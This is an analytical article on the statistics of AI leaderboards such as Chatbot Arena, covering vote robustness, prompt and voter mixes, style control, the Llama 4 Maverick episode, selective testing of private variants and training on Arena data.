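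| Data | Judges | Removed votes or games that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |

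Two old versions of GPT-4 held the top places on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4-0125-preview first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost one vote to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and another to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. Removing those two votes moved it into first place. Huang and colleagues gave the answers to GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, which judged both votes to be untypical of what users would prefer.

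This result is less alarming than the percentage suggests. Consider a model with 5,000 decisive votes against opponents of about its own strength. Removing two defeats that each had only a 5% chance of happening would raise its rating by about a quarter of a point, while the margin of error on that rating would be about 10 points. If removing two votes was enough to reverse the order of the GPT-4 models, they must have been almost level, and a confidence interval for the gap would already have shown that their order was unknown.

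Even a gap that exceeds its margin of error can depend on a small share of the votes. When a lead is only just significant in n direct battles, the leader has about 1.96√n more wins than losses, and removing that many of its wins would make the two models level. That is 133 votes out of 4,600 (2.9%), or 1,960 out of a million (0.2%). We should therefore expect small percentages in large data sets, and the basketball result shows that they also occur outside language models.

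MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, was the only language-model data set in which changing the leader required removing more than 1% of the votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions may be the reason. MT-bench also compared only six models, and a wide gap between first and second place would also make the leader harder to change.

Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on bootstrap intervals and found that, in some cases, a model was no longer the sole leader after they removed a small share of the votes. An interval describes how a rating would vary if all the votes came from the same random process, so it doesn't show whether a lead depends on a few strange votes, perhaps from careless or dishonest users. Huang and colleagues' method identifies those votes, so a leaderboard's staff can read them before announcing a new leader.

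### Votes that are not independent

The formulas so far treat votes as independent, but one person's votes all reflect the same tastes. Someone who likes brief answers may repeatedly choose the same model for that reason, so ten votes from that person contain less information about the wider public than one vote each from ten people.

A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If every user casts m votes and the correlation between two votes by the same user is r, the variance grows by a factor of

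1 + (m − 1) × r

With three votes per user and a correlation of 0.1, the variance rises by 20% and the margin by about 10%. With 50 votes per user at the same correlation, the margin becomes 2.4 times as wide. Chiang and colleagues reported an average of fewer than three votes per user in Arena's early data, but a small group may still have voted very often. Arena draws the models at random from a long list, so even a frequent voter will seldom see the same pair twice. That should limit the effect on any one gap, unless the voter favours a trait that appears in many models' answers. Arena's tables list the number of votes for each model but not the number of voters, so a reader cannot calculate the correction.

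The sandwich formula can account for users who vote more than once. In the ordinary version, G adds up the squared difference between each vote and its prediction. The clustered version adds up each user's differences before squaring the total. If a user chooses the same model three times in an evenly matched pair, the ordinary version adds 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to G, while the clustered version adds (3 × 0.5)² = 2.25. When a user's votes are unrelated, positive and negative differences tend to cancel, and the two versions agree on average. The bootstrap can make the same correction by redrawing users with all their votes instead of redrawing single votes.

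Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, design a leaderboard with clustered intervals for AI agents that operate a computer. Some battles would go to three judges instead of one, and all three would see the same two attempts at the same task, so an unlucky mistake by one agent could lose it three votes. The paper explains the method with invented examples and does not measure how much wider the intervals would be on a real leaderboard.

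Votes from different users can also vary together when they share the same conditions, such as a news story that brings many similar users or questions to the site on one day. Vote totals can then vary more than they would if the votes were independent, which statisticians call overdispersion. Differences between prompts do not cause overdispersion by themselves, and the ordinary formula still works if each battle gets its own randomly chosen prompt.

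Suppose the true win rate between two models averages 50% but typically varies by 5 percentage points from day to day. With 100 votes a day, chance alone would also move the daily result by about 5 points. Together, the two sources double the variance and make the margin of error 41% wider than the ordinary formula gives. With 1,000 votes a day, the true margin is more than three times the calculated one, because the extra votes reduce only the variation due to chance. Adding still more votes on the same day would hardly help, so the leaderboard would need votes from more days. It would also have to treat each day as a cluster to calculate the interval correctly.

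### Errors that remain with unlimited votes

After 84,109 votes, Claude Opus 4.6's rating has a margin of error of only 3 points. This margin reflects random error in the model's average appeal to Arena's users on the prompts they chose to write. A different mix of prompts could move the rating by more than 3 points, and more votes on the old mix would not reveal this. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore distinguish between an interval for a model's average performance, which narrows with more data, and a range for its rank on a new task, which may not.

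Collecting more votes also doesn't remove a bias that most voters share. Careless, random votes have a more predictable effect, since they pull every win rate towards 50%. If 10% of the votes between two models were coin flips, a win rate of 64% would fall to 62.6%, and the gap would shrink from 100 points to about 90. More votes would then narrow the interval around 90. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

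Selection causes a different error, because the highest of hundreds of ratings is more likely than the others to be inflated by luck, especially if it rests on few votes. A 95% interval is designed for a model chosen in advance, so it contains the true rating of whichever model finishes first less than 95% of the time. The same problem arises when a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result, because the published margin of error doesn't reflect the unpublished versions.

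## How does a gap change with the prompts and the voters?

A gap's margin of error does not account for changes in what people ask. If the prompts change, the gap between two models can grow, shrink or reverse, even though both models would answer every prompt exactly as before.

To see why, sort the prompts into types. Let w₁ be the share of prompts that belong to type 1 and p₁ a model's win rate against one particular rival on those prompts, and so on for the other types. The model's overall win rate against that rival is

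P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where the shares add up to 1. The win rates depend on the two models and the voters, while the shares depend on what people ask. If a fraction s of all prompts moves from type 2 to type 1, the overall win rate changes by

s × (p₁ − p₂)

Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles against another on coding prompts and 52% on all other prompts. It leads with any mix of prompts, by 14 rating points if none are about code and by 70 if all are. If it instead wins only 45% on the other prompts, it leads when more than a third of the prompts are about code and trails when fewer are.

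A model's leaderboard rating also reflects its battles against many other opponents, so the formula is exact only when two models are rated solely on their battles with each other. Still, every pair's win rate is an average over prompts and voters.

### Five points behind, or 105 ahead

In November 2025 LMArena opened a leaderboard called Arena Expert, which counts only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the expert ratings with the general ones, using data from 1 December 2025. It covers the 139 models with general ratings of at least 1,300 and applies style control, a correction for the length and formatting of answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 had almost the same general rating but very different expert ratings.

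| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |
| Lead of Opus 4.5 | −5 | +105 |
| Expected score of Opus 4.5 | 49.3% | 64.7% |

How much this affects an overall rating depends on the share of expert prompts. The next table combines the two win rates in different proportions.

| Share of expert prompts | Win rate of Opus 4.5 | Lead of Opus 4.5 |
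|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.3% | −5 points |
| 5% | 50.0% | +0.3 points |
| 20% | 52.4% | +16 points |
| 50% | 57.0% | +49 points |
| 100% | 64.7% | +105 points |

With 5% expert prompts, the two models are practically level, with ratings a third of a point apart. Shrinking the margin of error to that size would take nearly four million direct votes between them. A lawyer or engineer whose prompts all resemble the expert ones would still prefer Opus 4.5 almost two times out of three.

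The table assumes that the general ratings include no expert prompts. If 5% of the prompts behind those ratings were already expert ones, Opus 4.5 must have trailed by about 11 points on the other 95% to end up 5 points behind overall. Either way, changing a tenth of all prompts from general to expert would shift the gap between these two models by about 11 points. For comparison, the top ten models on Arena's November 2026 list span only 26 points.

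LMArena subtracts each model's general rating from its expert rating and calls the result the model's expert advantage. The median was +15 among the 42 "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and −9 among the 97 others. Individual models differed by far more than these medians. Opus 4.5 was at +85 without thinking and +52 with it, Grok 4.1 was at −25, and o1-preview, an early thinking model from OpenAI, was at −11. Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models ranged from +9 to +40, but its openly released Gemma models, at −33 to −70, brought the company's average down to −15.

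LMArena labels the expert scores "adjusted" but does not explain how it aligned the two leaderboards' scales. If it added the same number to every expert score, a different number could have turned Grok 4.1's −25 into a positive advantage. The choice of number would not affect the 105-point lead or the 24 points between the two medians. An adjustment that also stretched the scale would change the size of the lead but not its direction.

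The comparison also lacks vote counts and margins of error. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 105-point lead, because even 400 decisive expert votes per model would reduce the gap's margin of error to about 48 points. But LMArena picked this pair, out of 9,591 possible pairs among 139 models, to illustrate how much the rankings can differ. Opus 4.5 had the largest expert advantage of any model, so luck has probably inflated that advantage somewhat. The direction is easier to believe, since the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 57 points. LMArena presents the wider gaps as evidence that expert rankings distinguish models better, but smaller samples would also spread the ratings out, even without any real difference.

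The definition of an "expert" prompt is also unclear. LMArena describes the category as the hardest prompts from expert users, and a help page from Arena describes it as prompts "created by expert contributors". Experts normally vote on the answers to their own prompts, so the comparison changes both the prompts and the voters. These ratings therefore cannot show whether Opus 4.5 is better at hard questions or experts prefer its kind of answer to any question.

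Arena's newer figures on expert prompts measure dissatisfaction, not rating gaps. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) measured how often voters chose "both are bad" in battles between the 25 best models. The share fell from 17–20% before thinking models appeared to about 9% in the latest period. On expert software prompts it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026, while medicine, finance and law improved less. Gostev cautions that users' prompts and expectations have also changed since the site's early days. So a model that collected most of its votes in 2025 has faced a different mix of prompts from one that arrived in November 2026, and the rating gap between them is partly a comparison of results on different questions.

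### Hard prompts and greetings

Arena first gave difficult prompts their own ranking in May 2024. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) set out seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Meta's Llama 3 70B checked more than a million prompts against them, and the new category took the prompts that met at least six, about 20% of the total. A request to solve an integral step by step met six, for example, while "Hello" met none. Llama only sorted the prompts, and users' votes still determined the ratings.

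The much smaller Llama 3 8B was roughly level with an early version of GPT-4 across all English prompts, but it dropped significantly in the ranking for hard ones. Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama 3 70B on hard prompts. A model can look level overall and still be clearly weaker on hard prompts. By the mixture formula, if Llama 3 8B had won 40% of its battles against GPT-4 on the hard fifth of prompts, it would have needed to win only 52.5% of the rest to draw level overall. That would put it 70 points behind on hard prompts and 17 points ahead on the others.

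Li and colleagues also changed the mix of prompts behind the main ranking. Many first-time visitors typed only a greeting, so the team kept at most 25 copies of each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts, which removed 8.6% of the votes. This reduced the weight of greetings in the ranking without changing the models or the voters.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that over 1,000 of the prompts were simple greetings. Users named a winner in 79% of these battles, even though the answers often hardly differed. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular test of language models.

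### What Arena's users ask about

Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 topics and found that about 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI. They ranked the models by win rate within each topic and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, applied engineering and server administration. It was 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for the visible part of websites and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

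Some of this variation is chance. The votes covered 53 models and 53 topics, so each model received an average of about 70 decisive votes per topic. With 70 votes, a win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Jung and colleagues adjusted the win rates for small samples, but the remaining noise lowers the correlations, so the true rankings probably differ less than a correlation of 0.60 suggests.

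A few differences are too large to be due to chance. The Chinese model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. Someone choosing a model for mathematics would not have guessed this from the overall ranking, though such votes may not track correct answers.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people set the topic weights. In their example, a company developing a tutoring app for teenagers removes the programming prompts, gives more weight to school subjects and gets a ranking for that mix. The tool changes only the shares in the mixture formula, not the win rates, so the ranking still reflects the preferences of Arena's voters, and a teenager might judge the same explanations differently.

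### Ratings for a single prompt

Frick and colleagues took this idea as far as it can go in 2025 with a method called Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which treats every prompt as its own type. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that the scores now depend on the prompt x:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(x) − b(x)

The method trains a language model on all the recorded votes to learn which kinds of prompts favour which models, and then predicts these scores for a new prompt. Counting votes cannot produce them because a typical prompt has only one vote on one pair of models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a page on data for the method, lists 128,287 comparisons involving 53 models and notes that different pairs almost never receive the same prompt.

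A company could average such a system's predicted win rates over its own prompts, which would replace Arena's mix of prompts with the company's. The predictions should be most reliable for common requests. For an unusual request, the system relies on votes about loosely similar prompts, and there are too few votes on that exact prompt to check the prediction.

Arena has since released a router called Max, which uses more than five million votes to choose a model for each prompt. If one model were the best at everything, sending prompts to other models could only save money or time.

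### Do different people prefer different models?

The mixture formula applies to voters as well as prompts. Each w becomes a group's share of the votes, and each p becomes the win rate among its members. A gap can therefore change when the voters change, even if the prompts stay the same.

Arena's public vote data includes little information about the voters. Its rival Scale AI has its contributors' résumés, so it can link votes to the voters' jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that Scale's voters come from more than 100 countries and get free access to leading models, while other platforms attract mostly tech enthusiasts.

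Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, used 108,176 prompts from Scale's battles to test whether profession affects preferences. They fitted a model to the votes with and without 209 extra parameters for differences between professions, then used a likelihood-ratio statistic to measure how much the extra parameters improved the fit. If profession made no difference, the statistic would be about 209, give or take 20. It was 393, and still 305 after they controlled for the prompt's topic.

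This is strong evidence of some difference, though not necessarily a large one. Akaike's criterion, a common rule for deciding whether extra parameters are likely to improve predictions of new data, requires a statistic above twice the number of extra parameters, or 418 here. Neither result reaches that threshold. The test also assumes independent votes, so contributors who voted many times could have inflated both statistics.

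Some groups may differ more than the average. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models much higher than people in other jobs did. Engineers may also have asked different coding questions. They and other technology workers wrote half of Scale's prompts about managing large server clusters, compared with 30% of technology prompts overall. Controlling for a broad topic such as coding doesn't remove differences like these, so the engineers' preference for Claude could come from their prompts, their standards or both.

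Both the prompts and the voters differ between languages. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) ranked 52 models separately by language and topic, using about 89,000 decisive Arena votes. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last in votes from users writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking averages over groups with conflicting preferences.

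Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be paired with an opposite vote on the same two models. But if one model wins 64 of 100 battles, its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, so 72 votes cancel even if every language group has the same win rate. They also equate a 50-point gap with a 53% chance of winning, although the Elo formula gives 57%.

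A more serious problem is that Moondra and colleagues tested each separate ranking on the votes that had produced it. Some rankings rest on as few as 50 votes, which cannot determine the ratings of 52 models, and a ranking can fit so few votes very well by matching their random variation. The researchers also selected five rankings that together accounted for over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. They counted a vote as accounted for if any of the five predicted its winner with enough confidence. By that standard, a single ranking and its exact reverse would together account for every vote between models that were rated far enough apart. Real differences between languages are plausible, but showing them would require testing the rankings on votes that were not used to produce them.

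*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026), a study of individual voters, has a similar difficulty. It ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383 in a 2023 data set, who had at least 25 battles. The average rank correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo's update and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model. Gârbacea and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most users.

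These people wrote an average of 59 different prompts, and the data covered 20 models. With one battle per prompt, each model would have appeared about six times, giving its personal rating a standard error of about 140 points. The personal rankings would therefore have been unreliable even if everyone had the same tastes. The two methods also gave very different results on the same votes, which suggests a problem with the estimates. A plain Bradley-Terry fit gives an unlimited score to a model that has won all of its few battles, while Elo's update moves it only a limited distance. A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves agree more with each other than with other people's votes.

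On political questions, the voters' own opinions may matter as much as the quality of the answers. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive battles on disputed political or historical questions in which one answer took a side. These answers won 54% of the time, with a 95% interval of 44% to 65%. A result near 50% could mean that voters did not mind whether an answer took a side, or that some voted for these answers because they agreed with them and others voted against them because they disagreed.

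### Different electorates with the same ratings

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that votes on pairs can completely hide a division among voters. It describes two imaginary electorates that compare six models, named a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. In both electorates, the model whose letter comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pair. Because the win rates are the same, the Bradley-Terry model produces the same ranking for both, with a first and f last.

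If every pair meets equally often, the fitted ratings put a about 24 points ahead of b and 118 points ahead of f. These gaps imply that a will beat b 53% of the time and f 66% of the time, but the true rate is 60% for both. A reader also can't tell from the ratings which electorate produced them.

The difference matters to someone who tries only the top three models, a, b and c. Among the ten groups, everyone's favourite is one of these three. In the divided electorate, 40% of users like f best and these three least.

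Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability to identify this problem. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every excluded model, at most 1/k of users prefer it to everything on the list. The limit for a top three is one third. Since 40% of the divided electorate prefer f to a, b and c, the Bradley-Terry top three is not locally stable.

A simulation based on about 140,000 Arena votes tested whether this could happen on a real leaderboard. It used a separate Bradley-Terry ranking of the same 20 models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and gave each simulated user a randomly altered copy of one category's ranking. With small alterations, the overall top four and top five both violated local stability. With moderate alterations only the top five did, and with large ones neither did, because the users no longer formed big groups with similar tastes.

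The simulated users disagree because they belong to different prompt categories, so their disagreement is better evidence about the effect of prompts than about differences between people. One person may write prompts in several categories and want a different model for each. Errors in the category rankings could also make the groups look more distinct than they are.

Haghtalab and colleagues also propose an alternative ranking method that repeatedly finds users poorly served by the models chosen so far and adds models that suit them. In the simulations, its rankings were locally stable at every length. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For a full ranking, it allows roughly 64/k of users to prefer the same excluded model, where k is the number of models on the list, so it guarantees nothing for lists of 64 or fewer models.

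The method would also need more votes from each person. It has to choose each person's battles based on their earlier votes, and the number of comparisons per person grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. The average user in Arena's early data had voted too few times for that.

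## How much of a gap comes from style, selective testing or tuning for votes?

In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, was tied for sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models. Many people who had used both thought Claude should rank higher. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed part of the discrepancy to presentation. When LMSYS adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth place and GPT-4o mini fell to 11th.

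### Comparing answers of equal style

The adjustment, called style control, adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model: their length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS measures length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. For each feature, it calculates the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

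z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

If one answer has 520 tokens and the other has 500, z is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. If they have 40 and 20, z is 20/60, or about 0.33, because the same 20 tokens make one answer twice as long. LMSYS then normalises the values to compare the effects of different features.

The four values enter the formula alongside the models' scores:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

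The regression adds four columns to each battle's row and estimates the style coefficients γ₁ to γ₄ together with the scores of all the models. When two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and only a − b remains. The adjusted gap therefore predicts how people would vote if the two models' answers had the same style.

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with length alone and with formatting alone.

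| Feature | Coefficient, all four | Length alone | Formatting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | – | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | – | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | – | 0.056 |

Of the style features, length matters most. If LMSYS normalised in the usual way, by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains 0.249 in log-odds, or 43 Elo points, which raises an even chance of winning to 56%. An answer with one standard deviation more lists gains about 5 points. The formatting coefficients are larger when the regression leaves out length, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists, headers and bold text, so these coefficients then include some of the effect of length.

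Suppose one model leads another by 30 points and its answers are on average half a standard deviation longer. Length then accounts for about 22 points of the lead, which leaves an adjusted gap of about 8.

LMSYS published the effect of each adjustment on the models' ranks:

| Model | Original rank | Length alone | Formatting alone | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
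| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models shared sixth place before the adjustment and were up to 14 places apart after it. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS adjusted only for formatting and two when it adjusted only for length, so its plain layout seems to have lost it more votes than its brevity did. On hard prompts, adjusting for both moved Claude 3 Opus up from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini down from 4th to 11th.

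### What the adjustment assumes

Each model has its own score in the regression, so the length coefficient comes from variation between battles. If the same two models meet many times and each wins more often than usual when its answer is relatively long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

A model may write more when it knows more about a subject, so voters who prefer its longer answers may be rewarding better content rather than length. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. If half of the length coefficient reflected better content, the adjustment in the earlier example should remove 11 points instead of 22, leaving a gap of 19 points instead of 8. But if models ramble when they don't know the answer, the coefficient understates how much voters like length itself.

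An experiment could separate the two by showing voters a longer or shorter version of the same answer at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that its analysis was observational and that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

The choice of features is also a judgement about what counts as style. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* says that Scale AI's competing leaderboard adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. A slow answer may annoy a voter without being any less accurate, but someone who waits for answers all day could reasonably count the delay against the model. Style control also removes the effect of lists on ratings, even though a clear list is part of what makes a set of instructions good.

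One set of style coefficients may not suit every kind of prompt. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, so it returned its search leaderboard to the unadjusted Bradley-Terry model while it studied those effects.

A company can also appeal to voters through traits that the regression does not include. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 Arena post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added two such traits, emoji count and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sorted answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them.

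These win rates probably overstate the effect of tone, since they don't account for length or for which models wrote the answers. In the full regression, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The emoji coefficient was almost zero. Even so, adding tone and emojis to the length and formatting controls noticeably raised Claude 3.7 and lowered xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

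### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick earlier that month. Its launch announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on his blog, advertised a leaderboard rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which put the model in second place. Meta released a different version to the public, and that version came 32nd when LMArena tested it (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). It ranked behind older competitors such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Digital Watch, *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*).

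LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in a podcast interview (quoted in Willison, 2025) that the released version was "further down" because it had no such tuning.

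Style control would have shown readers only part of the difference between the experimental and released versions. It moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. If length and formatting alone had made it more popular than the released version, the adjustment should have moved it much closer to the released version's 32nd place. The remaining difference must come from traits that the four features do not capture, such as tone, or from the content of the answers. But a fall of 30 places may correspond to fewer points than it suggests, since The Decoder found that neighbouring models often differed only marginally.

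The case shows that two versions of one model from the same month can have very different preference ratings. The versions may also have differed in capability. Meta never released the experimental one, so outsiders could not run both on the same capability benchmarks.

### The best of ten equal variants

A company can raise its published rating without changing a model if it tests several variants and publishes only the highest rating. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 5 points. Some will score too high by chance and others too low. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant should score about 7.7 points above its true rating.

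| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, and it shrinks as votes accumulate, because more votes reduce the standard error. It has little effect on the odds in a single battle, but it can change a model's rank. On Arena's list of 30 November 2026, 7.7 extra points would have moved Gemini 4 Argon from second place to first.

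In practice, variants usually differ in quality. If their true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 17 points above the average variant. About 14 of those points are real and 3 are luck. The company has found a variant that voters do prefer, and collecting more votes will confirm it. Voters may prefer it because it is more accurate, or because it is friendlier or more talkative.

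### Twenty-seven private variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how often companies select in this way. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and others at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified private variants by asking the anonymous models which company had made them. They found 27 from Meta, all tested shortly before the launch of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had 16 more on the separate leaderboard for images.

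Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so these counts are approximate. Meta also had a major launch during this period, which may have made its testing look more unusual than it was.

Singh and colleagues argued that Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few favoured companies test many variants and withhold the poor results. LMArena denied this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any company could submit as many models as Arena had capacity for. It also said that larger labs submit more because they develop more models, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That count included image models, while Singh and colleagues found four Cohere variants on the main site and had submitted all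 four themselves for their study. But a rule open to everyone can still favour companies that know how to use it, and LMArena agreed to state explicitly that companies could test multiple variants.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the best score. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. If the scores are normally distributed, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second requires about 27.

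LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation that started from real Arena data and gave every variant the same true strength. The best of 50 variants gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

LMArena's number is plausible. With 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents, and no winner in 36% of them, a rating has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good variants should then gain about 11 points, as in the table. Luck alone cannot produce a gain of 50 or 100 points with that many votes.

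But LMArena's simulation leaves out any gain from choosing between variants that really differ. LMArena says it did this deliberately, because helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That defence is fair if the rating is used to find out which model voters prefer, but weaker if it is used to measure capability, because a company that chooses among 27 variants by their Arena scores is selecting for whatever voters like.

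Singh and colleagues also tested selection on LMArena itself by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, since the margin of error on the 17-point gap is about 30 points, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. With errors of that size, the better of two identical entries would score about 6 points too high on average.

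They then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere's internal tests had found no clear winner, with each version slightly ahead on some of them. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point gap is a little larger than its margin of error of about 34, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

LMArena's other defence was that fresh votes remove the bias. Once a company has chosen its variant, new votes on that variant are no longer selected for being high. If a rating based on 3,000 votes is 7.7 points too high, 9,000 fresh votes reduce the excess to about 1.9 points. Fresh votes correct well for luck, but they don't change a variant's real appeal to voters. They also take time to accumulate, and newspapers and company announcements often report the launch-day rating.

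### Who gets the votes and prompts

The more battles a company's models are in, the more examples the company can also get of what Arena's users ask. A company that runs a model on its own computers receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. Companies whose models run elsewhere could see public data or ask for 20% of the data on their own models.

Singh and colleagues estimated that 61.4% of the data went to companies that keep their models' weights private, including 20.4% to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. The makers of 83 models with published weights received 29.7%, and those of 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. On some days in early 2025, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

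LMArena disputed the figure for open models, saying that these models accounted for 40.9% of battles and that the researchers had left out some, such as Llama and Gemma. The estimates are close once the categories match, because 29.7% and 8.9% add up to 38.6%. LMArena did not deny the unequal sampling, but said it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience.

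Unequal sampling affects a rating's margin of error more than its expected value, because the calculation gives less weight to frequent match-ups. Retiring a model is more likely to distort its rating, because the rating then reflects only the prompts people submitted while the model was active. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena listed only 47 as retired.

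The prompts are more useful to a company because they often recur, so it can use past prompts to partly predict future ones. Among 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### Training on Arena data

To see how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere language model with about 7 billion weights. They gave each copy the same amount of training but a different share of examples from Arena battles. The other examples came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instructions, mathematics, code and several languages.

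They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Implied gap to Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

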